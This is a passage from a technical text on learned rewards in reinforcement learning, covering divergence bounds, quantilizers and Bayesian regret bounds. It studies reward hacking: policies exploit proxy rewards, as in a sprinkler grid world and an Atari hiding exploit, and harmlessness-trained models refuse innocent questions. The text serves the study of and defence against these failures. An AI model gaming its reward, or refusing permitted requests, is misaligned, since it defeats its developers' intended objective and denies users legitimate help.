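Accuracy predicted performance much less precisely when 17 of the reward models were used for reinforcement learning. The language model being trained (the policy) started with an average score of 54.1 on a set of tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to about 60. But performance dropped sharply if the reward model was built from a different base model than the policy, and some of the most accurate reward models brought little or no improvement.

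Part of the reason may be that picking from 16 responses is a weak form of optimization. If the language model gives response $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, the chance that $y$ is the response picked is at most the chance that it appears among the 16:

$$P(\text{pick } y) \le 16\,\pi(y)$$

A bad response with an inflated score that appears once in a million samples can therefore be chosen at most 16 times in a million. Reinforcement learning can make it the usual response, although a penalty for departing from the original model limits this. Malik and colleagues used such a penalty. They reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their scores wouldn't show a decline later in training.

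Accuracy also leaves out how large the differences between scores are. Suppose a model can give a good response or a bad one, with scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, and gives the good one with probability $p$. Training adjusts the log-odds of the good response, and the slope of the expected reward is

$$p(1-p)(r_1 - r_2)$$

Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 rank two responses as correctly as scores of 1 and 0, but the slope is 50 times smaller. Rescaling all the scores doesn't help if the large differences are between responses that the model almost never gives.

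Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a general version of this. The time needed for a given gain in reward grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores over the model's initial responses. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger.

One set of experiments used another reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. One reward was built to rank every pair of responses correctly but with only small differences in score. It raised the true reward more slowly than rewards that correctly ranked only 59–66% of pairs of responses from the model being trained. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the variance of the scores and −0.28 with accuracy on the trained model's own responses. A measure that combined variance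 and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation comes from a handful of rewards, including the one built to have small score differences, so it isn't a general rule.

These results concern the speed of training, not its final outcome. A perfectly accurate reward model is always best for choosing among finished responses. Training long enough with an inaccurate one can bring the true reward back down.

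A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on whose responses are used to test it. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model entirely on responses from an existing dataset. It ranked 76% of pairs from that dataset correctly, but only 59% of pairs written by the language model it would be used to train. A second reward model, trained on that language model's own responses, scored 63% on the dataset pairs and 66% on the language model's pairs. The first reward model would have looked better in a test on the dataset, yet they found that reward models with this pattern trained language models poorly and tended to be exploited.

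Better reward models do often train better language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports reinforcement learning on several fixed reward models, with results averaged over four chat benchmark scores. Three of the reward models also appear in Malik and colleagues' ranking:

| Reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Average score of the trained language model |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 40.9 |
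| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 38.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 75.3 | 34.4 |

The order is the same in both columns, but two reward models with nearly identical accuracy led to results almost 4 points apart. The chat benchmarks also use other language models as judges, so a response that gets high scores from both the reward model and the judge counts as an improvement even if people would dislike it.

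Scoring the optimized policy with a reward model not used in training can at least expose errors that this model doesn't share with the training reward. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), policies trained mainly on a harmlessness reward refused innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training reward scored these refusals positively, while the separate reward model scored them negatively. This conflict didn't arise on another dataset, where the prompts were harmful and so refusing was the right response.

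## What can be guaranteed close to demonstrated behavior

Many of the failures in the last section came from policies that moved into behavior the data barely covered. A developer who can't check an inferred reward there can still limit how far a new policy moves from a base policy, such as the demonstrators' behavior or an imitation of it. Within that limit, evidence about the base policy bounds how much the new one can lose.

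### How evidence about one policy applies to another

Let $d_b$ be the distribution of states and actions under the base policy and $d^\pi$ the distribution under the new one. The ratio $w = d^\pi/d_b$ is how many times as often the new policy takes a given action in a given state. The chi-squared divergence measures how far this ratio is from 1:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{d_b}\left[(w-1)^2\right]$$

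The $\chi^2$ divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the new policy ever does something that the base policy never does. If the new policy keeps only a fraction $q$ of the base policy's behavior, in the same relative proportions, then $\chi^2 = 1/q - 1$. A value of 2 corresponds to specializing in a third of what the base policy does, and a value of 10,000 to constantly doing something that the base policy does about once in 10,000 steps.

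An average under the new policy is a reweighted average under the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product by the sizes of its two factors, then gives a bound on the reward error $e = \hat R - R$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[e] = \mathbb{E}_{d_b}[w\,e] \le \sqrt{1+\chi^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d_b}[e^2]}$$

For example, the fertilizer line has a root-mean-square error of 0.47 over the farmers' choices. A policy with $\chi^2 = 2$ therefore has an average error of at most 0.81, but for $\chi^2 = 10{,}000$ the limit is 47.

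### Correlated proxies

A bound on the error counts harmless differences against a reward, since doubling a reward changes its values but not its optimum. Laidlaw and colleagues avoid this by using correlation. Take each reward, subtract its average under the base policy and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the results $Z$ for the true reward and $\hat Z$ for the proxy, which can be an inferred reward. The proxy is $r$-correlated if

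$$\mathbb{E}_{d_b}[Z\,\hat Z] = r > 0$$

Let $g = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[Z]$ be the new policy's gain in true reward over the base policy and $m = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\hat Z]$ its gain in proxy reward, both per step and in standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is finite, the theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues is

$$g \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(m - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof applies the same inequality to the difference $\hat Z - rZ$. Under the base policy, this difference has average zero and variance $1-r^2$. Its average under the new policy, $m - rg$, is therefore at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

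Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimizing a correlated proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy's. If the right side of the theorem is at least zero, reward hacking hasn't occurred. They therefore train policies to maximize the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In theory, the penalty's weight should be $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, so it can be smaller when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward.

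### The exact worst case

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found a sharper bound by solving for the worst true reward that has the given correlation. Cauchy–Schwarz also leads there. Split the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder $U$ that is uncorrelated with it:

$$Z = r\,\hat Z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;U$$

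Averaging under the new policy gives $g = rm + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[U]$, so the only unknown is how low the average of $U$ can go. Now split the change in behavior in the same way, as $w - 1 = m\hat Z + v$. The part $v$ is uncorrelated with the proxy and has a variance of $\chi^2 - m^2$. Only $v$ can affect the average of $U$, which is therefore at least $-\sqrt{\chi^2-m^2}$. The result is

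$$g \ge r\,m - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - m^2}$$

No one can improve this bound without assuming more, because some reward with correlation $r$ meets it exactly. For that reward, the remainder $U$ is lowest where the new policy makes behavior more frequent for reasons unrelated to the proxy.

| Correlation $r$ | Proxy gain $m$ | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues |
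|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 10,000 | −43 | −39 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

In the middle row, the policy's proxy reward is five standard deviations above the base policy's, but its true reward could be 39 standard deviations below. Both bounds are positive exactly when $m > \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}$. With $r = 0.9$ and $\chi^2 = 10{,}000$, this requires a proxy gain of more than 44 standard deviations.

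When each amount is weighted by how often the farmers choose it, the fitted line has a correlation of 0.995 with the true reward. Always choosing three bags has $m = 0.86$ and $\chi^2 = 0.91$, which guarantees a gain of 0.81 standard deviations, or 3.5 units of reward. The actual gain, from 17.5 to 21, equals this guarantee because, with three options, only two rewards have the right average, spread and correlation, and the true reward is the one with the smaller gain.

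Nobody chose four bags or twenty, so $\chi^2$ is infinite for a policy that chooses either. This leaves both the safe extension and the disastrous one without a bound.

If $r$ is known, the bound can also warn of a failure within covered states. In the three-state world, the inferred reward gave the instrumental state a small credit, which led the optimizer to stay there forever. While the robot cycles as intended, that reward has a correlation of $r = 0.995$ with the true one. Staying put has $m = 0.36$ and $\chi^2 = 101$, so the bound allows a loss of up to 0.60 standard deviations, which is exactly what the robot loses.

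A guaranteed gain over the base policy doesn't by itself bound regret. Laidlaw and colleagues add that if the base policy falls short of the best policy by at most $\epsilon$, the new policy's regret is at most $\epsilon$ minus the guaranteed gain. With twenty bags in the barn, the farmers' reward falls short of the best amount's reward by 7.5, so always choosing three bags has a regret of at most 4. But calculating that shortfall requires knowing the reward for five bags.

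Sometimes no policy has a positive guarantee. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves on the base policy under both rewards, yet the bound is not above zero for any policy. Someone who relied only on the bound would keep the base policy and miss the improvement.

### Five environments with and without the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in the simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, on a language model, and in a small grid world. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. For the language model, the proxy was a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward.

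Nobody can compute $w$ directly in a large environment, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and estimated $\log w$ from its output. They alternated between updating the classifier and updating the policy, lowering the policy's reward wherever the estimated ratio was high.

The table shows the median true reward over five runs. The penalized policies use the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures.

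| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

With the penalty, the policy trained on the proxy did better than the base policy in every environment. In traffic and glucose control, it achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved. In the pandemic environment it achieved only 11%, so the penalty can also prevent most of the improvement.

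The researchers chose the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which is impossible when the true reward is unknown. In the traffic experiment, setting the weight too high did far less harm than setting it too low. The best weight, 0.00004, gave a true reward of −1.15. A quarter of that weight gave −54.35, nearly as bad as no penalty, while five times the weight gave −1.85, still better than the base policy.

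These experiments test the penalty, not inverse reinforcement learning, because only the language model's proxy was learned. The base policies in the three larger simulations imitated, respectively, a standard model of human driving, an insulin controller, and a mixture of real and invented lockdown strategies.

### Why limiting each action is not enough

Comparing the two policies' action probabilities in each state would be simpler and require no classifier, but small changes in what an agent does at each step can add up to a large change in where it ends up.

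Suppose a robot works beside a pit it can't climb out of. At each step, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling in under the base policy and a 1 in 100 chance under the new policy. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the share of discounted time in the pit rises from 9% to 91%. The average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is only 0.003, because the robot acts almost identically under both until it falls and then has no choices left to make. But the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures is about 8.

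Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness is general. For any penalty that grows with a standard divergence between action probabilities, and any correlation between 0 and 1 for the proxy and true rewards, some environment has a policy that beats the base policy on the penalized proxy but has a lower true reward. In their construction, the two rewards agree in the states where the base policy spends most of its time, but disagree about a state that the agent can't leave.

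The glucose simulation shows the same effect. A policy that tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Even at their best settings, penalties on action probabilities gave true rewards of −74.8 thousand and −73.4 thousand, slightly worse than the base policy's −72.6 thousand.

Language models that give one response to one prompt are an exception. The prompt doesn't depend on the model, so the model's action probabilities determine its occupancy measure, and the two kinds of penalty coincide. If we treat each token as a separate action, the penalties still coincide for the KL divergence, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The equivalence can fail when a model uses tools or holds a conversation, because its next input then depends on how the world or another person responds.

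### Why chi-squared constrains more than KL divergence

Both divergences are averages over what the new policy does:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[\log w], \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[w] - 1$$

If the new policy does something a million times as often as the base policy, that behavior adds about a million times its probability under the new policy to $\chi^2$, but only about 14 times that probability to the KL divergence.

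Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in a state that the base policy visits once in a billion steps, and otherwise behaves like the base policy. The table compares this state with one that the base policy visits a million times less often. The last column gives the largest average loss each state can cause if the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy.

| Base policy's visits to the state | KL divergence | $\chi^2$ | Largest possible loss |
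|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in $10^9$ steps | 0.15 | $10^5$ | 316 |
| 1 in $10^{15}$ steps | 0.29 | $10^{11}$ | 316,000 |

The possible loss and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ both grow a thousandfold, while the KL divergence hardly changes. A limit on KL divergence therefore can't bound the loss if we know only the true reward's correlation with the proxy and its spread under the base policy. The earlier results on heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty rely on the same gap. A KL limit can still be enough if the reward has known upper and lower bounds, or if its extreme values are rare enough.

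In the experiments, the chi-squared penalty usually did somewhat better than the KL penalty. For the language model, the median true reward was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL. When a separate language model compared the responses with the base model's, all five chi-squared runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL runs had about the same median, but one won only 12%. In the pandemic simulation, however, a KL penalty on the states the policy visited gave the best result, −10.24.

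### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues turned their exact bound into a training method that uses max-min optimization. Each step improves the policy's result under the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They compared this method with the chi-squared penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues.

They also found a practical weakness in the earlier method. In the traffic simulation, the classifier's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout training, and a classifier that guesses has a loss of $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$. The penalty thus depended on an estimate of $w$ that contained almost no information. Training the classifier for longer brought its loss below 0.2. (Laidlaw and colleagues had checked the estimate for one policy in the glucose simulation, where it was accurate.)

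In the worst-case scores below, the base policy (called the reference policy in the paper) scores zero. The scores exclude anything the reference policy never did, because no bound exists for that behavior.

| Environment | True reward, reference | True reward, penalty | True reward, max-min | Worst case, penalty | Worst case, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
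| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |

Max-min training greatly improved the worst case in most environments, though with smaller gains in true reward in three of them. All ten worst-case scores are still negative, so none of these policies is guaranteed to match the reference policy. An exact copy of the reference policy would score zero, so training didn't find the policy with the best guarantee. True reward nevertheless rose under the max-min policies in all five environments, because the worst reward function that the correlation allows is usually a strange one, and the policies did much better under the true one.

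One way to exclude strange rewards is to assume more about their form. In a linear variant, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. When they used the proxy's features, training against the worst such reward gave worst-case scores of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic. When they recalculated the worst case with the true reward's features, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The guarantee therefore covers only rewards built from the listed features. The true reward in traffic depends on commuting time instead of speed, and the one in the pandemic includes political cost, which the proxy omits.

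The linear variant can also help diagnose a policy, because the weights of the worst reward show where the policy is vulnerable. For this pandemic policy, the worst reward put almost all its weight on political cost. Before deploying the policy, a developer who saw this could ask whether political cost matters.

### Sampling from the top instead of maximizing

The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is also a restrained policy, but its guarantee doesn't involve correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues list it among the alternatives to their penalty. It takes the plans that the base policy might produce, ranks them by inferred reward, and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$, in proportion to how likely each is under the base policy.

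Let $p(x)$ be the probability of plan $x$ under the base policy and $c(x) \ge 0$ the harm it does. Each plan in the top fraction becomes $1/q$ times as likely as before, and all the others drop out, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{x \in \text{top } q} p(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}[c]$$

If ordinary behavior causes an accident once in a million plans, picking at random from the top 1% of those plans, ranked by inferred reward, causes one at most once in 10,000. This bound holds however bad the inferred reward is, even if an enemy designed it. As the fraction $q$ (1% here) approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer over the plans that the base policy could produce, and the bound becomes useless.

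People can sometimes measure the harm done by the base policy, unlike $r$. If they watch 10,000 ordinary plans and see no accident, they can be 95% confident that the accident rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If it is, picking from the top 1% of plans causes an accident at most 3% of the time. This holds only if people recognize accidents when they see them and a plan does the same harm whoever carries it out. A purchase that is harmless when one person makes it may be harmful when a million copies of a system make it at once.

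The method has to choose among whole plans, because picking from the top half at each of ten steps could make a harmful plan $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times as likely as under the base policy, instead of twice as likely.

The quantilizer's bound limits harm but doesn't promise any benefit. For that we can treat each plan as a single action and use the correlation bound with $\chi^2 = 1/q - 1$. Suppose the inferred reward of plans is normally distributed under the base policy and $r = 0.9$:

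| Plans to pick from | Proxy gain $m$ | $\chi^2$ | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Top fifth | 1.40 | 4 | 0.64 |
| Top twentieth | 2.06 | 19 | 0.18 |
| Top hundredth | 2.67 | 99 | −1.8 |

The guarantee improves with moderate selection but disappears under stronger selection. The actual result may be much better than the guarantee. If the two rewards were jointly normal, picking from the top 1% would gain 2.4, but we can't tell from a correlation alone whether they are.

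### Why these guarantees don't reach the optimum

All of these bounds apply only to a restrained policy. They do not correct the inferred reward, and optimizing it without restriction may still produce the car that never moves from the on-ramp or the field with twenty bags. If a developer later weakens the penalty, widens the set of actions or reuses the reward in another system, the guarantee no longer applies.

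The correlation bounds also depend on $r$, the learned reward's correlation with the true reward, which nobody observes. Laidlaw and colleagues show that $r \ge 1-\epsilon$ if the learned reward's mean squared error under the base policy is at most $\epsilon$ times the variance of the true reward. This result applies to learning from direct measurements of the true reward. Demonstrations and comparisons contain only choices, and a model can predict choices well whatever $r$ is.

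Earlier examples show how much a reward that fits the behavior can differ from the true one. The driver who always turns left could be maximizing one reward or minimizing its negative, and those two rewards have a correlation of −1. In the three-state world, the reward inferred from snapshots predicted the rate of every choice exactly, but its correlation with the true reward is only 0.69 while the robot cycles as intended.

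A reward can also correlate poorly with the true reward and still have a good optimum. The shaped reward at the junction is safe to optimize as long as the roads stay open, but its correlation with the true reward over the two steps of a trip is about −0.8, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it.

Rare behavior makes $r$ hard to estimate, even for someone who can look up the true reward. Suppose one in every 10,000 of the farmers' choices is twenty bags. The correlation between the line and the true reward then drops from 0.995 to 0.76. But a random sample of 1,000 records has about a 90% chance of containing no such choice, in which case the correlation in the sample would still be about 0.995.

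Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no principled method exists for choosing $r$ when it is unknown. For each environment, they tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case score. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A good score isn't evidence that the chosen value is right, because the same policy's score changes with $r$. Their traffic policy has a worst-case score of −2,795 if $r$ is 0.1, −268 if it is 0.3 and −22 if it is 0.9. The assumed value also affects what the policy learns. In the tomato environment, the policy trained with 0.4 earned a true reward of 8.24, while the one trained with 0.7 earned 0.16, far below the reference policy's 5.96.

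They suggest measuring $r$ by obtaining the true reward for a sample of the base policy's states and actions, for example by asking people to score them. With 100 scores and a sample correlation of 0.9, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.85 to 0.93, if both rewards are roughly normal. That is precise enough to guarantee a gain for the policy with $m = 1$ and $\chi^2 = 2$, but the policy with $m = 5$ and $\chi^2 = 10{,}000$ would need a correlation above 0.9987.

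## What can be guaranteed by assuming something about the reward

The bounds in the last section don't apply to a fourth bag of fertilizer, because no farmer ever spread four. To guarantee anything about a choice nobody made, we have to assume some connection between its reward and the rewards of choices people did make. The guarantee can fail if that assumption is false, so it matters whether we could tell from the demonstrations that it is.

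### Rewards that add up known features

A common assumption is that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The vector $\phi(s,a)$ lists the features, such as the time a ship saves and the ice it avoids, and $w$ lists their unknown weights. The return of a policy $\pi$ is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ lists each feature's discounted total under $\pi$.

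Abbeel and Ng's guarantee follows in one line. If the weight vector has length at most 1 and $\pi^E$ is the demonstrator's policy, then

$$\left|J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi^E)\right| = \left|w \cdot \left(\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi^E)\right)\right| \le \left\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi^E)\right\|$$

If the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by at most $\delta$, and the matching policy's feature totals differ from the demonstrator's by at most $\epsilon$, then the matching policy's regret is at most $\delta + \epsilon$, whatever the weights are. This holds even if the policy never enters a demonstrated state. For example, a ship can take a route that no recorded captain has taken, as long as it saves as much time and avoids as much ice as the captains did.

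But even if a recovered reward fits perfectly, its optimum may not have matching totals, and then the guarantee doesn't cover that optimum. Suppose a captain always takes the middle of three routes. The true weights are 0.8 for time saved and 0.6 for ice avoided, and the recovered weights are 0.6 and 0.8.

| Route | Time saved | Ice avoided | True return | Recovered return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
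| Coastal | 1 | 8 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Northern | 7 | 1 | 6.2 | 5.0 |

The captain's route is optimal under both the true and the recovered weights, so the recovered reward is in the feasible set. But the coastal route scores just as high under the recovered reward, so an optimizer may choose it and earn a fifth less than the captain under the true reward. A policy that matches the captain's feature totals earns the same true return as the captain.

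Assuming more about the weights can guarantee that the learner does better than the demonstrator. If neither weight is negative and the weight vector has length 1, a fourth route with totals of 6 and 6 beats the captain's by at least 1, whatever the weights are. Arora and Doshi describe a method by Syed and colleagues that treats the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the weights. Here too, the guarantee applies to the policy that does best against the adversary, and an optimizer that uses a single set of weights may choose a different policy.

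In practice, the demonstrator's feature totals are estimated from a finite number of demonstrations. Lazzati and colleagues prove that with linear rewards, the number of demonstrations sufficient for scoring candidate rewards grows with the number of features, not the number of states. But worst-case bounds can still require many demonstrations, as Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022) show for small grid worlds in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They calculate that Abbeel and Ng's bound requires about 1.6 million demonstrations to guarantee with 95% confidence that regret is at most a tenth of the gap between the best policy and a random one. The same guarantee for half the gap requires about 65,000.

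### When a feature is missing

The guarantee also fails if the true reward depends on a feature that isn't on the list. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives an example with five cells in a row, whose rewards rise from −1 at the left end to 1 at the right. The demonstrator heads right and then moves back and forth between the last two cells. The learner observes only whether it is in the middle cell. A policy that heads left and moves between the first two cells spends just as much time in the middle, so it matches the demonstrator perfectly on that feature but earns the negative of the demonstrator's return.

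Haug and colleagues bound the possible loss with a quantity $\rho$ that they call the teaching risk. If the true weight vector has length 1 and the learner sees some of the features exactly and misses the rest, $\rho$ is the length of the part of the vector that belongs to the missing features. A policy that matches the visible totals within $\epsilon$ then satisfies

$$\left|J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi^E)\right| \le \epsilon + \rho D$$

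where $D$ is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two policies. If the learner sees only the time that ships save, $\rho = 0.6$ and $D = 9.2$, so the bound allows a loss of 5.5 even with a perfect match. Taking the coastal route a third of the time and the northern route otherwise matches the captain's time saved, and loses 1.0. In Haug and colleagues' grid-world experiments, too, learners usually did much better than the bound suggested. Calculating $\rho$ requires the true weights, however, so a learner can't use the bound to check itself.

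Demonstrations sometimes reveal that the inferred reward is missing a feature. For example, a reward for time saved alone predicts that the captain will take the northern route, but the captain doesn't. Haug and colleagues prove that whenever the missing features matter, an optimal demonstrator looks suboptimal under every nontrivial reward built from the remaining features. But the proof assumes that the region of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. In a finite environment the region has corners, so a missing feature can go undetected. Suppose the northern route was closed while the captain was sailing. The middle route then saved the most time, so time saved alone explains every trip. When the northern route opens, an optimizer of time saved takes it and earns 6.2 instead of 7.0.

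Also, when the captain's behavior doesn't fit the assumption about the reward, either the assumption is wrong or the captain may have made a mistake. The linear variant of max-min training had the same weakness, since its positive guarantees turned negative once the researchers used the true reward's features.

### Rewards that change gradually

Another assumption is that similar states have similar rewards. Suppose the true reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and the inferred reward by at most $\hat L$. Let $s$ be a new state and $s_0$ the nearest demonstrated one, at distance $d$. Going from $s$ to $s_0$ changes the inferred reward by at most $\hat L d$ and the true reward by at most $Ld$, so

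$$\left|\hat R(s) - R(s)\right| \le \left|\hat R(s_0) - R(s_0)\right| + (L + \hat L)\,d$$

*The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization* (2024) uses a similar argument for neural networks trained on images.

The bound grows quickly with distance. The fertilizer line has an error of 0.33 at three bags and a slope of 6, while the true reward changes by up to 30 per bag at some point between zero and twenty bags. At four bags, the bound on the error is 36 and the actual error is 3.3. At twenty, they are 612 and 323. Even an analyst who knew that three bags are worth 21 could guarantee only that four are worth at least −9, though they are actually worth 24.

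A smaller $L$ would tighten the bound, but demonstrations can't show that a smaller $L$ is correct. Observed differences show only that the reward is at least that steep, and it could be steeper elsewhere. For example, the true reward rises by 7 between one bag and two, and by 5 between two and three. If an analyst set $L$ to 7, the bound at twenty bags would be 221, which is less than the actual error. If a ship's hull fails at 80 centimeters of ice, the reward drops suddenly there and no finite $L$ is large enough.

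The error at the demonstrated state is also unknown, because behavior doesn't reveal reward values directly. At the junction, the shaped reward predicted the drivers' choices as well as the true one did, but it overvalued the left turn by 9.

More data would shorten the distance to the nearest demonstrated state, but only slowly when states have many dimensions. The typical distance shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/k}$ for $N$ examples in $k$ dimensions. Halving it takes twice as many examples in one dimension and about a million times as many in twenty.

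*Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) gives a sample size for bounding the highest and lowest values of a smooth reward from direct measurements:

$$N \ge \left(\frac{L \times \text{diameter}}{\epsilon}\right)^{k} \log\frac{1}{\delta}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Suppose the reward can change by ten times the tolerated error from one side of the space to the other. With two dimensions, about 300 measurements are enough for 95% confidence, but ten dimensions require 30 billion. The result holds only in the region the measurements enclose.

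*DNNR* (2022) makes a similar calculation for a standard regression problem. Ordinary nearest-neighbor prediction needs at least about $10^{15}$ training examples to guarantee an error of 0.1. Also using estimated gradients reduces that number by several orders of magnitude.

### Rewards drawn from a prior

These worst-case bounds give an unlikely reward as much influence as a likely one. A Bayesian analyst weights rewards by their probability instead. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this to bound the loss of a policy $\pi$:

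1. Choose a prior over rewards and update it on the demonstrations with a behavioral model, usually logit choice. The result is the posterior, $P(R \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto P(\mathcal{D} \mid R)\,P(R)$.
2. Draw many rewards $R_1, \dots, R_n$ from the posterior.
3. For each one, compute the regret that $\pi$ would have if that reward were the true one, $X_i = \max_{\pi'} J_{R_i}(\pi') - J_{R_i}(\pi)$.
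4. Sort these losses and report a high quantile, such as the value that 95% of them fall below.

Trinh and colleagues correct for the finite number of draws. With 1,000 draws, they would report roughly the 961st smallest loss instead of the 950th, which makes it 95% certain that the reported value is at least as high as the posterior's true 95% quantile.

Unlike the feature-matching guarantee, this bound applies to any policy, including the one that is optimal under the inferred reward. It can therefore certify that policy if the prior and the behavioral model are correct.

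Trinh and colleagues tested the bound as a way for a robot to decide when it has enough demonstrations. The robot found the most probable reward, optimized it, and stopped requesting demonstrations once the bound on the resulting policy's regret fell below a threshold. In a 5-by-5 grid with four features, the bound came close to zero after five or six demonstrations, and the true regret was almost always below it. Abbeel and Ng's bound, by comparison, requires 65,000 to 1.6 million demonstrations.

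They also tested a driving task, a lunar lander and a task in which a robot has to avoid lava. In the grid and driving tasks, the robot's judgment that it had seen enough demonstrations was almost always right. A simpler rule, which stopped once the policy matched every held-out action, needed more demonstrations but was not significantly less accurate across all the tasks. It probably helped that the simulated demonstrators started from states drawn at random from the whole environment, so the held-out actions tested the policy throughout it.

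The method's accuracy stayed above 95% until around 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal, although it began to wrongly declare success more often somewhat earlier. Eleven people then taught robots in the grid and driving tasks. The bound-based rule needed demonstrations in about a quarter of the states, compared with more than half for the held-out rule. Participants rated the bound-based rule's policies 4.3 and 4.2 out of 5 in the two tasks, compared with 4.0 in both for the held-out rule, but these differences weren't statistically significant.

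In all these tests, the robot knew which features the reward depended on. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) tried a similar bound on Atari games, where the reward features were learned. In *Seaquest*, a policy that did nothing had a high predicted return when averaged over the posterior, but the 5% quantile of its return was low, so a cautious developer would have rejected it. In *Beam Rider*, the bound correctly ranked an exploit, in which the ship hid between the enemies' lines of fire, below two better policies.

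But the method gave the policy trained on the inferred reward a higher expected return and a higher lower bound than the policy trained on the game's real score, even though the second policy performed better. If the posterior's other rewards share the inferred reward's error, a quantile doesn't expose it.

### Where the prior takes over from the data

In an earlier example, a reward agrees with the true one at one, two and three bags of fertilizer but gives twenty bags 381 instead of −200. Suppose these two rewards are the only candidates. Each choice among one, two and three bags has the same probability under both rewards, so the posterior probabilities equal the prior ones, no matter how many choices the analyst observes.

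The 95% bound on the regret of spreading twenty bags is 0 if the prior probability of the false reward is 96%, but 225 if it is 94%. The guarantee therefore depends on a difference of two percentage points in the prior that no demonstration could confirm.

The example also shows a weakness of quantiles, which ignore how bad the cases beyond them are. Brown and Niekum suggest alternatives such as conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. With the 96% prior this is 180, so the farmer would see the risk. This measure still depends on the prior, and would be zero if the prior gave the true reward no probability.

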